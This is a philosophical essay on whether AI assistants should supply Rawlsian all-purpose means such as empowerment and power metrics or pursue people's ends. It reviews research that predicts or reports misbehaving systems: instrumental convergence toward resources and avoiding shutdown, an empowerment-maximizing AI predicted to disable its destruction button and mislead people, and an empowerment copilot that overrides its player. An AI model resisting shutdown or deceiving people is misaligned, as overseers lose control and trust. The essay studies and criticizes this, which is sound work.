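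A defender of extrapolated ends can easily accept this, since they think goods matter only because they help people achieve their ends. A Rawlsian would find it much harder to accept, because officials could no longer tell who is worse off by looking at what people have. Sen would have to withdraw his claim that a person with more of one functioning and no less of any other is doing better.

Anyone who gives up dominance needs another way to compare people. If we compare the values in the table directly, the result depends on how we scale each person's values. On the current scale, Chloe with b (32) is better off than Ben with b′ (20). Doubling all of Ben's values would not change how he ranks anything, but it would raise his value for b′ to 40 and make him better off than Chloe.

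One method avoids this by choosing a reference bundle and asking how many copies of it each person would consider as good as what they have. If the reference bundle is one unit of each good, Ben values a copy at 4, so a is worth 8 copies to him. Chloe's b is also worth 8 copies to her. The method respects both people's rankings and needs no common scale of satisfaction. But the answer depends on the bundle we choose:

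| Reference bundle (free time, income) | Ben with a | Chloe with b | Who is worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 8 | 8 | Neither |
| 2, 1 | 4.6 | 6.4 | Ben |
| 1, 2 | 6.4 | 4.6 | Chloe |

Tungodden and Vallentyne reject the method because no single reference bundle is neutral between everyone's ways of valuing goods. Even if an AI knew exactly how Ben and Chloe would rank every bundle after perfect reflection, someone would still have to choose the reference bundle before the AI could tell which of them to help first.

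## Measuring all-purpose means so that an AI system can promote them

An AI would not need a reference bundle if it could count how many different aims each person is able to achieve. Computer scientists have proposed measures of this kind and trained AI systems to increase them. Such a measure would give an AI a goal-agnostic objective, so that it could help people without knowing or guessing what they want. This approach relies on the idea behind Rawls's primary goods, that some things are useful whatever one's goals. A well-known argument about the dangers of AI relies on the same idea.

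### What is useful for almost any goal

Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Rawls and Nick Bostrom both try to say what agents have reason to do without specifying the agents' goals. Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent AI would have reason to acquire resources and remove threats to itself, almost whatever its goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Even an AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of π could use more computers, and people might stop it by switching it off.

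Rawls draws a hopeful conclusion from the same idea that alarms Bostrom, partly because Rawls's parties have to agree on principles with one another. Their interest in means therefore leads them to secure a share for everyone, whereas Bostrom's AI might be able to take whatever it could use.

Several philosophers doubt that the idea applies as widely as Bostrom's argument requires. Sharadin says that the argument depends on what counts as promoting a goal. He considers accounts based on the probability of achieving the goal and accounts based on how well the action fits it, and argues that neither kind supports the claim that almost any superintelligent agent has reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

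Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an AI whose desires are chosen at random and asks which choices they would favour. He finds biases toward leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later, but none toward survival, resources or better technology. He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. More options aren't always better either, since a long menu takes longer to choose from and people with shorter menus may resent you.

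Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe by seeking power would require showing that many AIs would want power enough to disempower humanity to get it.

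These doubts do little to weaken Rawls's argument, because his parties do not have to give up anything they value to get their shares. Gallow's point about what people give up to pursue options would not apply to an AI that provided those options without requiring any sacrifice. The AI would still have to consider his point about long menus, and it could often open one option only by closing another.

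### Flexibility, power and empowerment

The economist David Kreps gave a formal account of why someone might want options before knowing their own tastes, in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He considered a person who chooses between menus now and will choose an item from the menu later. He assumed that a larger menu is never worse. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to an even larger menu brings none either. Kreps proved that anyone who ranks finite menus consistently in this way acts as if they valued a menu M by the formula

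V(M) = Σₛ max u(b, s)

Here s is a taste the person might turn out to have, and u(b, s) is the value of item b to someone with that taste. For each possible taste, we take the value of the best item on the menu, and then we add up these values.

Rawls's trustee could use this formula. Suppose Ana values life in her convent at 10, Ben values playing in a quartet at 10, Chloe values running a shop at 10, and each values the other two lives at 0. A society that offers only quartets and shops scores 0 + 10 + 10 = 20. Adding convents raises the score to 30, but adding a second kind of shop that Chloe likes no better than the first adds nothing. Variety therefore raises the score only when it gives someone a life they value more. But the trustee has to know which tastes to include, because convents would add nothing if Ana's tastes were left out.

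Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a similar measure in 2021 for agents that act over time. As Thorstad presents it, an agent's power in a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward the agent gets in its present state, and V*(s) is the most it could get from now on. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is an average over the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present reward, and the fraction in front turns future rewards into an amount per period. If the trustee's client is equally likely to be Ana, Ben or Chloe, and can have a quartet or a shop in every future period but not a convent, the client's power is (0 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 6.7.

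Turner and colleagues used this measure to study an AI's power over its own future. They proved that if one state offers all the options of another and more, it gives at least as much power under most ways of reassigning rewards to outcomes. Being shut down offers only one future, so most of these reassignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a large network of states that an AI can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reassignments favour going there. A natural objection is that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, so a sensible agent would value them similarly. But if so, we can't learn much about what an agent will do by counting the states it can reach. Williams used washing powders to make a similar point, that we can't learn much about people's freedom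 by counting their options.

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, does not mention goals or rewards at all. It measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next:

Empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is what the person does and S′ is the state that results. H measures uncertainty in bits, so I is how much learning the person's action would reduce our uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose between their actions. If Chloe has four buttons and each reliably opens a different door, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of the buttons open the same door, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If each of the four buttons opens a door at random, it is 0.

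*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. One door is too small for the person to get through, and two others lead to the same place. Opening all four therefore gives the person no more empowerment than opening two well-chosen ones. If a door is too narrow for Chloe's wheelchair, the robot gets no credit for opening it. Empowerment therefore meets Sen's objection that Rawls measures goods rather than what people can do with them. But empowerment doesn't take into account whether Chloe wants to go through any of the doors.

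### Robots that clear a path

Du and colleagues tested whether a robot could help a person by raising their empowerment. They simulated a person on a grid who walks straight toward a goal but cannot move the heavy blocks in the way. A robot can move the blocks but is not told the goal. Du and colleagues compared a robot that maximized the person's empowerment with robots that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. They ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

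| Robot | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.9) |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.4) | 100% (2.6) |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers it from all the spaces on the grid | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |

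The robots that inferred goals sometimes pushed a block onto the real goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, so the robot learned nothing more about the goal. The empowering robot never made this mistake, but it was slower because it cleared paths the person did not need. Inference worked better when there were few candidate goals and one of them was right. The simulated person could not tell the robot where they were going, which made inference harder than it often is in real life.

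The same researchers then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the flags. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained only to land successfully and 50 with one that also received a small bonus for empowerment. Computing empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated it by simulating ten random futures and measuring how widely the final positions varied. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the empowering one, which kept the craft slower and steadier. They also said the empowering copilot did more to make parts of the task easier. They reported more control with it, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of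 questions.

This is good evidence that empowerment can help, but not that it can replace a goal, since both copilots also received rewards for landing in the right place. When the researchers made the empowerment bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and hovered, which kept the craft easy to control.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in more complicated settings. They measure "effective empowerment", which is the influence of a person's actions on later states given how the person actually behaves, not how they might. Their assistants did better than earlier ones on harder versions of the block-moving task and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Using actual behaviour makes the measure easier to estimate and directs help toward things people do. But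 it also brings back the problem of adaptive preferences. If Chloe has stopped trying to board buses, a step-free bus adds nothing to her effective empowerment until she tries again.

Myers and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, raising effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for how well people achieve their goals on average. The theorem applies to people who choose better actions more often than worse ones, who can eventually reach any state, and who value the far future almost as much as the present. It also assumes that all goals are equally likely, meaning that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the possible states has the same probability.

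That last assumption leaves out people like Ana almost entirely. If there are ten possible states, the chance that someone places more than 90 per cent of their reward on a single one is 10 × 0.1⁹, or one in 100 million. Most of the people the theorem averages over care to some extent about many outcomes, and so plausibly benefit from having more of them within reach, but real people are often much more single-minded.

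### An assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied empowerment to language models that help people write code. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the obvious parts and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make.

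Their method uses the fact that predictable text carries little information. If anyone could guess the next line, typing it gives the programmer hardly any influence over how the program turns out. The researchers took partly written programs and used a language model to estimate how likely each possible continuation was. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest stretch of the real continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. Nobody had to rate the assistant's suggestions. Formally, the method uses a single sample to estimate an upper limit on the empowerment of the next step. Ellis and colleagues call this a rough approximation.

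They first tested the assistants on 554 programming problems, with a larger language model standing in for the programmer. Training for empowerment raised the success rate by an average of 192 per cent over a baseline trained to imitate the programmer's code. Then 18 people tried two assistants on a coding problem for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which.

| | Empowering assistant | Baseline |
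|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Seventy-eight per cent of participants said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more, and 61 per cent found its suggestions more relevant, though the second result could easily be due to chance.

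People may have liked getting fewer and shorter suggestions, but the simulations suggest this is not the whole explanation. Assistants limited to ten tokens (short pieces of text) had their suggestions accepted nearly as often in some tests but produced fewer working programs. However, all the problems came from programming competitions, and Ellis and colleagues say ordinary code may differ a good deal.

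The method also relies on ends more than its name suggests. The assistant can identify the obvious line only because it has learned what programmers usually want at that point. It doesn't need to know what this programmer is building, but its help is most useful to people whose next step is common.

### When two people share a room

In all these experiments the assistant helps one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) added a second person to small grid worlds like Du's and found that an assistant trained to empower one person could greatly reduce the other's influence and rewards. For instance, a robot that clears the boxes from Ben's path may leave them in Chloe's. Training the assistant to empower both people reduced the problem, but the person it had originally served then did worse.

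An AI that serves many people therefore needs something like Rawls's distributive rule as well as a measure of means. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have tried to supply both in two papers. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an objective for AI systems and tries it in a small simulation. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives a revised version from explicit assumptions.

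They cite Sen's capability approach as their inspiration, but they count goals instead of listing capabilities. They think such a list is difficult to draw up and requires an AI to understand what the items mean. A goal is any set of states of the world that someone might want to bring about. The AI needs to predict, for each goal, how people would act if they had it, but it forms no beliefs about which goals they actually have.

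A person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

C(g) is the person's chance of achieving goal g, reduced slightly for every step they have to wait. The sum covers all the goals they might have. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of four goals they choose has log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Someone with eight possible goals and a 50 per cent chance of achieving whichever they choose has log₂ (8 × 0.5²), or 1 bit. Without the squaring, both would have 2 bits, so squaring gives more weight to options a person can rely on.

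Heitzig and Potham chose the exponent 2 partly for symmetry. If Chloe has full control over four outcomes, her power is 2 bits. If one of the four happens at random whatever she does, her power is log₂ (4 × (1/4)²), or −2 bits, whereas her empowerment in Klyubin's sense would be 0.

### Sharing power between people

To combine the power of different people, Heitzig and Potham use the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

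The sum is over people, and the number ξ determines how much inequality matters. Suppose ξ = 1. If Ben and Chloe have 2 bits each, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and P is 1. If Ben has 3 bits and Chloe has 1, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8, and P is about 0.68. The AI therefore prefers the equal division, although the total is 4 bits in both cases. Heitzig and Potham use similar formulas to discourage the AI from making people powerful at one time and powerless at another, and from taking risks with their power.

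In 2025 they recommended ξ = 1 because it protects a person's last choice. If Ben and Chloe each have two options, the AI will not reduce Chloe to one, however many it could give Ben in return. But the 2026 version includes a more general result, that this protection is guaranteed only when at most 2^ξ − 1 other people gain, which is one person when ξ = 1. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have two options each, so that the sum is 3/2. If the AI can give Ben and Chloe eight options each by leaving Ana with one, it will take away Ana's last choice, because doing so lowers the sum to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 5/4 and raises P.

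Guaranteeing this protection against gains to eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33. At that level, the AI's objective would depend almost entirely on the person with the least power. The formula would closely resemble Rawls's rule about the worst off, with bits of power in place of primary goods.

Every additional person also adds a positive amount to the sum and so lowers P, however good their prospects are. An AI that could influence how many people were born would then have a reason to prefer fewer. Heitzig and Potham say problems of population ethics are likely to arise, as they do in theories of welfare.

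### Menus, buttons and beliefs

The 2025 simulation had one robot and one person on a grid, with a locked door between the person and their goal. The robot did not know the goal and received rewards only for the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The objective can therefore produce useful behaviour that takes several steps, but the grid was tiny and the person was simulated. Most of the other predictions come from mathematical analysis of equally simple cases.

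Heitzig and Potham predict that the AI would sometimes ask people to confirm an order. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and each step of waiting reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. If the AI obeys immediately, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.964. Asking twice gives 0.958, slightly less than asking once, so the AI would ask once and then act.

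They also predict that the AI would not overwhelm people with options, because people make more mistakes when they choose from a long menu. But their formula can still favour a menu that leads to many mistakes. Suppose Ben is about 20 times as likely to pick the option he wants as any other given option. A menu of about 19 options scores highest, though he would choose wrongly from it about 47 per cent of the time. With five options he would be wrong only 17 per cent of the time, but the AI would score this as less power, 1.8 bits instead of 2.4.

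The predictions about switching the AI off are more worrying. Heitzig and Potham expect that it would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. In one of their simulations, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without. The AI leaves the pause button working only if the person has less than about a one in eleven chance of pressing it at each opportunity. So an AI that considers itself very helpful would disable the button for the people who most often wanted to use it. Heitzig and Potham call their AI corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, but this is a large exception.

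Heitzig and Potham also concede that the AI might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them to cooperate. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. They are not sure that all such effects are bad, because the AI would mislead people or resist being switched off only when this increased human power as they measure it. This is less reassuring if the measure is wrong, and they expect it to miss some subtle aspects of power. They therefore want the AI to favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one. They also call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach and for tests with real people.

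### Seven lives Ana does not want

Suppose Ana could live in eight ways, as a nun or in one of seven other occupations, and she wants only to be a nun. If her order closes and she can be certain of entering whichever of the other seven she chooses, her power is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. If she can live as a nun but can't do anything else, her power is log₂ 1, which is 0. The AI would therefore choose the first situation for her, even though she doesn't want any of the seven lives it offers.

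One defence of the measure is that a convent nobody can leave is a bad place to live, even for someone who wants to stay. Rawls would also insist that Ana be free to go. But suppose she can stay in the convent or leave to work in a shop. She then has 1 bit, and the AI would still close the convent if doing so opened the seven other occupations to her. If all seven are already open, keeping the convent as an eighth adds only 0.19 bits, the same as any other occupation would.

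This result follows from an assumption Heitzig and Potham call neutrality, that a person's power depends on how many goals they can achieve and with what probability, not on which goals these are. Weighting all goals equally also gives them a simple way to index different goods. Rawls's measure at least explicitly includes freedom of conscience, so a society that closed Ana's convent by force would violate her basic liberties whatever else it offered her.

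The measure is also not fully neutral, because someone has to decide what counts as one goal. If the AI's model of the world distinguishes twenty kinds of motorbike but only one kind of prayer, a motorbike shop makes up to twenty goals achievable and a chapel only one. Heitzig and Potham recognize that the choice of goals can distort the measure and be manipulated. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But the number of states still depends on how finely the model divides the world, which they acknowledge could cause problems.

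Thorstad's criticism of Turner applies here too. If we reassigned Ana's values at random among the eight lives, the convent would be her favourite only one time in eight. We can't infer anything from that about how likely she is to leave, because she acts on the values she has.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI starts out ignorant of people's goals and gradually gives more weight to the ones they seem to have. Suppose it has watched Ana for some years and gives the convent a weight of 0.93 and each of the other seven lives 0.01. Her score is now log₂ 0.07, or −3.8 bits, if only the other seven lives are open to her, and log₂ 0.93, or −0.1 bits, if only the convent is, so the AI would keep the convent open. But it would no longer be goal-agnostic, and if it had misread Ana, it could make the same kind of mistake as the robots that pushed a block onto the goal.

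## Should an AI system supply means or pursue people's ends?

An AI that kept Ana's convent open because it had watched her pray there for years would be acting on a guess about her ends. If the AI guessed right, it would help her far more than one that only counted her options. But an AI that acts on such guesses will sometimes be wrong, and people may lose something even when it is right.

### What a wrong guess costs

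Suppose an AI manages some of Ben's affairs and thinks he wants to join the touring quartet. It can accept the place on his behalf, or it can free up some money and a month of his time for him to use as he likes. Accepting the place is worth 10 to Ben if he wants to tour and −20 if he doesn't, because he would be under contract. The money and time are worth 8 either way. If p is the probability that the AI is right, it should accept the place only if

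10p − 20(1 − p) > 8

which requires p to be above about 0.93. An AI that is right nine times in ten should give Ben the means, and one that is right nineteen times in twenty should sign the contract. So this argument for means becomes weaker as AI gets better at predicting people. It also ignores the obvious alternative, which is to ask Ben. Asking is usually best when he knows the answer and has time to give it.

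Another argument for supplying means applies even if the AI is certain to be right. If it signs the contract for Ben, he joins the quartet he would have chosen, but without choosing it himself. Yudkowsky had a similar reason for preferring an AI that gives everyone a flat million dollars to one that tops up their earnings to a target. People don't want to make every decision themselves, though, and Ben would be glad to let someone else book the trains.

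Means may also be easier to agree on. In "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020), the political philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that AI developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. He argued against trying to find the true moral theory and build it into AI systems, because people would still disagree about which theory is true. He discusses three ways to find fair principles: looking for ones that many moral traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose for AI behind a veil of ignorance; and combining people's views through voting or discussion.

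Ana and Ben could probably both accept an AI that protects their liberties and makes sure they have enough to live on. But Gabriel's argument is about the principles that govern an AI, and these could include helping each person pursue their own ends. Someone who did not know whether she was Ana or Ben would have reason to want an assistant that would help her with prayer if she turned out to be Ana and with quartets if she turned out to be Ben. Rawls's parties ask for all-purpose means because nobody can tell them what they care about, but an assistant can find out what the person it is helping cares about.

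### When a helper may overrule someone

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices for their own good. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give an example in which it seems justified. Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto the downtown train. His friend grabs his hand and pulls him off. He is annoyed until she explains.

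London and Heidari think she was right because the case meets four conditions:

1. She knows what he would choose, given his own goals and values, if he were well informed and thinking clearly.
2. He is ignorant of some fact that would change his choice.
3. She cannot tell him in time for him to choose for himself.
4. The burden she puts on him does not outweigh the risk of leaving him alone. She could not justify injuring him, or stopping the whole train.

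Fred's request for the wrong box does not meet the third condition, because a helper can tell him where the diamond is. Oddly, that condition is easier to meet when the helper's reasons are harder to understand. For example, a superintelligence might be unable to explain to Fred in any reasonable time why he should give up his way of life. The first condition rules out most such cases, since it refers to the values Fred has now. If he spent decades becoming someone else, he might choose differently because his values had changed, but this would not show that he is now making a mistake by his own standards.

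Yudkowsky was stricter than this about human helpers, who he thought should go no further than a friend would readily agree to. He allowed exceptions, such as parents with their children, but said nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. He did not hold an AI to the same limit because of the genie that warns Fred about a dangerous wish and then grants it.

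The genie example shows that a powerful helper should sometimes refuse a request, which is less than Yudkowsky needs. Refusing leaves Fred where he was, but carrying out what he would want after years of education changes his life without his agreement. Yudkowsky restricts human helpers because they predict badly and like to meddle, and both reasons may also apply to actual AI systems. Nobody has shown that these systems can reliably predict what a person would want after long reflection. They may not have inherited our tendency to meddle, but the companies that train them earn money when people rely on them, which could have a similar effect.

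### Help that changes nothing important

London and Heidari reserve the word "assistance" for help that either improves a person's real freedom, which they define by a minimum level of basic capabilities such as those on Nussbaum's list, or advances the person's own plan of life. Their example of a weak benefit is a smart speaker that lets people play music without picking up a phone, because it adds something to what a person can do but usually makes little difference to their life.

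To make this precise, they start from Sen's set Q of all the functionings a person could achieve. They rate each way of living by how well it serves each of the person's considered goals, without adding up the ratings. One life beats another only if it does at least as well by every goal and better by at least one. The lives in Q that no other beats form a set they call M.

Suppose Ben's goals are his playing and his home life, and he rates his options like this:

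| Option | Playing | Home life | In M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touring quartet | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| Local quartet | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| Teaching | 4 | 6 | No, the local quartet beats it |

If an AI finds Ben a call-centre job, which he rates at 1 and 5, it enlarges Q without helping him. It would advance his plan of life by finding a better rehearsal space for the local quartet, which would raise the quartet's first rating to 7 and still leave Ben to decide which quartet to join.

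London and Heidari also set two rules for an AI. It must leave a person at least one way of living above the minimum. For every life in M, it must also leave the person some life that is at least as good by all of their own goals. The second rule would have stopped the AI from closing Ana's convent to open seven other occupations, because none of the seven is as good by her values.

London and Heidari's approach combines means and ends. Everyone is entitled to the basic capabilities whatever they want from life, and above that minimum, each person's own plan is what counts. This also gives Chloe some protection. If she has stopped hoping to travel, travelling no longer improves her life by her own ratings, but being able to get around is still a basic capability. However, London and Heidari treat people's values as fixed, so their definitions don't show how to help her reconsider that hope.

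The second rule is too strict for an AI that serves more than one person. If the AI coaches Ben's rival Tom for an audition and Tom wins the only place in the touring quartet, Ben loses a life in M and gains nothing as good. London and Heidari count any change an AI makes to a person's resources or surroundings as an interaction with that person, so the rule, taken literally, forbids the AI to coach Tom. Rawls avoids this problem because he entitles Ben only to a fair opportunity to compete for the place.

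Tools affect how people live, even when nobody intends them to and whoever supplies them makes no such judgments about lives. Ratti and Graves point out that remote medicine changes the cost of care and also the relationship between doctors and patients, and that social media have influenced what people think friendship is. An AI company could give everyone the same tools for making music without having any view about string quartets, and fewer people might still come to hear Ben. An AI that pursued people's ends would have side effects too, so this is a reason to watch the effects of both approaches rather than to favour one.

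### What a good assistant would do

Serving Ben's ends need not mean satisfying his preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that much of AI research wrongly equates the two. People's preferences are often incomplete, and people usually form them from values and reasons. Preferences also change. When Ben's change because he learns something, an AI can aim at what he would prefer if he were better informed. But he might also practise jazz to come to love it, or stop wanting things because he can't have them. In those cases, more information does not settle whether an AI should serve his old preferences or his new ones. And an AI that only had to satisfy whatever he wants at the moment could succeed by making him want something easier to provide.

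Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should meet the standards of its role, so a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, and may put the person's values ahead of their immediate request. It lets those values change but doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help with something harmful. When someone must choose between options that are hard to compare, it helps them make an informed choice without taking a view on which is best. For instance, it could tell Ben what a year of touring is like and put him in touch with someone who has left the quartet, but it wouldn't tell him to go.

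This is a sensible description of how to help Ben, who knows he wants to play quartets but doesn't know which one to join. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that developers already do something like it. The people who compare a chatbot's answers during training usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they want for themselves. But the ideal of a good assistant is vague about paternalism. It doesn't settle whether an assistant should pour someone a third whisky without comment, as a good butler would, or say something, as a good nurse would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the standards for society to decide.

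In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", which would record why a person values something and how it fits with their other values. The term "thick" comes from philosophers' discussions of concepts such as cruelty, which both describe and evaluate. The paper's many authors include Gabriel and Jobst Heitzig, who has also proposed measuring people's power without knowing their goals.

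A ranking of options can show that someone puts their career before their relationships, but not whether they do so out of ambition or under pressure. Edelman and colleagues think such omissions do harm as information passes between institutions. A person's wish for meaningful connection becomes a measure of engagement for a recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for investors. An assistant with a thicker model of what people value might recognize that someone who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

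Edelman and colleagues criticize attempts to correct people's preferences by removing the effects of bias, addiction or ignorance. Someone has to decide what counts as an addiction or as full information, and can't do so from the preferences alone. Separating Ana's vow from Chloe's abandoned hope raised the same problem. But thick models have it too. Edelman and colleagues compare them to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence without deciding what anyone should say. Their grammar would separate values from fads and cravings, and considered changes of mind from changes due to outside pressure. Ana's sisters would say that she had discovered a value, while a hostile brother might say that the convent had worn her down. Edelman and colleagues hope that philosophical theories of moral learning will help draw such lines, but they acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

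### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two large AI companies have published documents describing how their models should treat people's wishes. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that the company uses its constitution to train Claude and that the content directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though Claude may not always live up to it. The January 2026 version asks Claude to consider the aims behind a request as well as what the person literally asked for. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and should also give weight to their long-term flourishing. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy.

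Anthropic also accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can simply write it. If they have said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account. This is a short extrapolation of the kind Yudkowsky recommended to friends.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which the company describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another value is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. So the Spec includes both people's ends and the means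 to pursue them.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that comes close to rejecting extrapolated volition as a basis for action. OpenAI writes that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. The model should consider how a person might respond to new information or a chance to reconsider. It can warn someone about to send an angry email that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

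Both companies therefore let a model use a person's likely second thoughts as a reason to speak up. They differ more on long-term interests. Anthropic gives these a weight of their own, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on prompting the person to consider them. If Ben asks for a plan to practise six hours a day and mentions a sore wrist, either model should warn him. If he considers the warning and still wants the plan, OpenAI's passage gives the model less reason to keep pressing him. Anthropic asks Claude to keep caring about the wrist but to lean toward letting him decide.

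Neither document shows how models behave in practice. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the values conflict. Edelman and colleagues object more generally to writing values as ordinary text, because developers have to keep patching vague principles as new situations arise.

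### Users who like having their minds made up

"Who's in Charge?" (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, provides some evidence about whether giving people what they ask for can weaken their judgment. The researchers used automated classifiers to examine about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, looking for three ways an AI might reduce a person's control over their own life. It might confirm false beliefs, such as that someone is persecuting them; make value judgments for them, such as declaring that their partner is abusive; or take over their actions, for example by writing a personal message that they send word for word.

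| Severe potential for | Rate | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

Milder cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. The rates were higher when people discussed personal subjects such as relationships. In many of these conversations, the person had asked for this kind of help and repeatedly returned for more.

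People rated conversations that could disempower them higher than other conversations. When there were signs that they had acted on a judgment or message that was not really their own, ratings fell below average, and some people said they should have trusted their intuition. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

These results are a good reason not to treat approval as proof that an AI is serving someone's ends, but they are weaker evidence that the AI made anyone's judgment worse. The classifiers mostly measured the potential for harm within a conversation, and the researchers did not follow up with people. Someone who asks an AI what to think about their marriage may already have lost confidence in their judgment. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

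The study does not clearly favour means over ends either. A ready-made message is all-purpose help, but it can still leave a person less able to decide what to say. An assistant that understood the person's ends might have written less of the message. The results do count against an assistant that serves only present wishes, which is why both companies ask their models to consider what people would think later.

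### Is access to AI a primary good?

If an AI can help with almost any plan of life, access to AI may itself belong on Rawls's list of primary goods. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for broad access in similar terms, saying that AI should help people with problems in health, education, work and everyday life, among other areas. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Access meets roughly the same criteria that put income on the list and keep natural talent off it: it is useful for many different ends, governments can distribute it, and officials can check who has it.

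Access to AI could be a primary good even if Ana wants nothing to do with it, because Rawls lets people decline their share of a good. But it doesn't need its own place on the list if anyone can buy it cheaply, since an adequate income already covers it. A separate entry makes more sense if companies or governments restrict the best systems, or if people need AI, as they might need a lawyer, to deal with employers, courts and public offices.

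Sen's objection to primary goods also applies here. London and Heidari treat an AI system as a commodity, and people differ in what they can do with the same commodity. Ratti and Graves give the example of a bicycle, which is far more useful on the cycle paths of the Netherlands than in a desert. An assistant that works only by voice would be of little use to someone who cannot speak.

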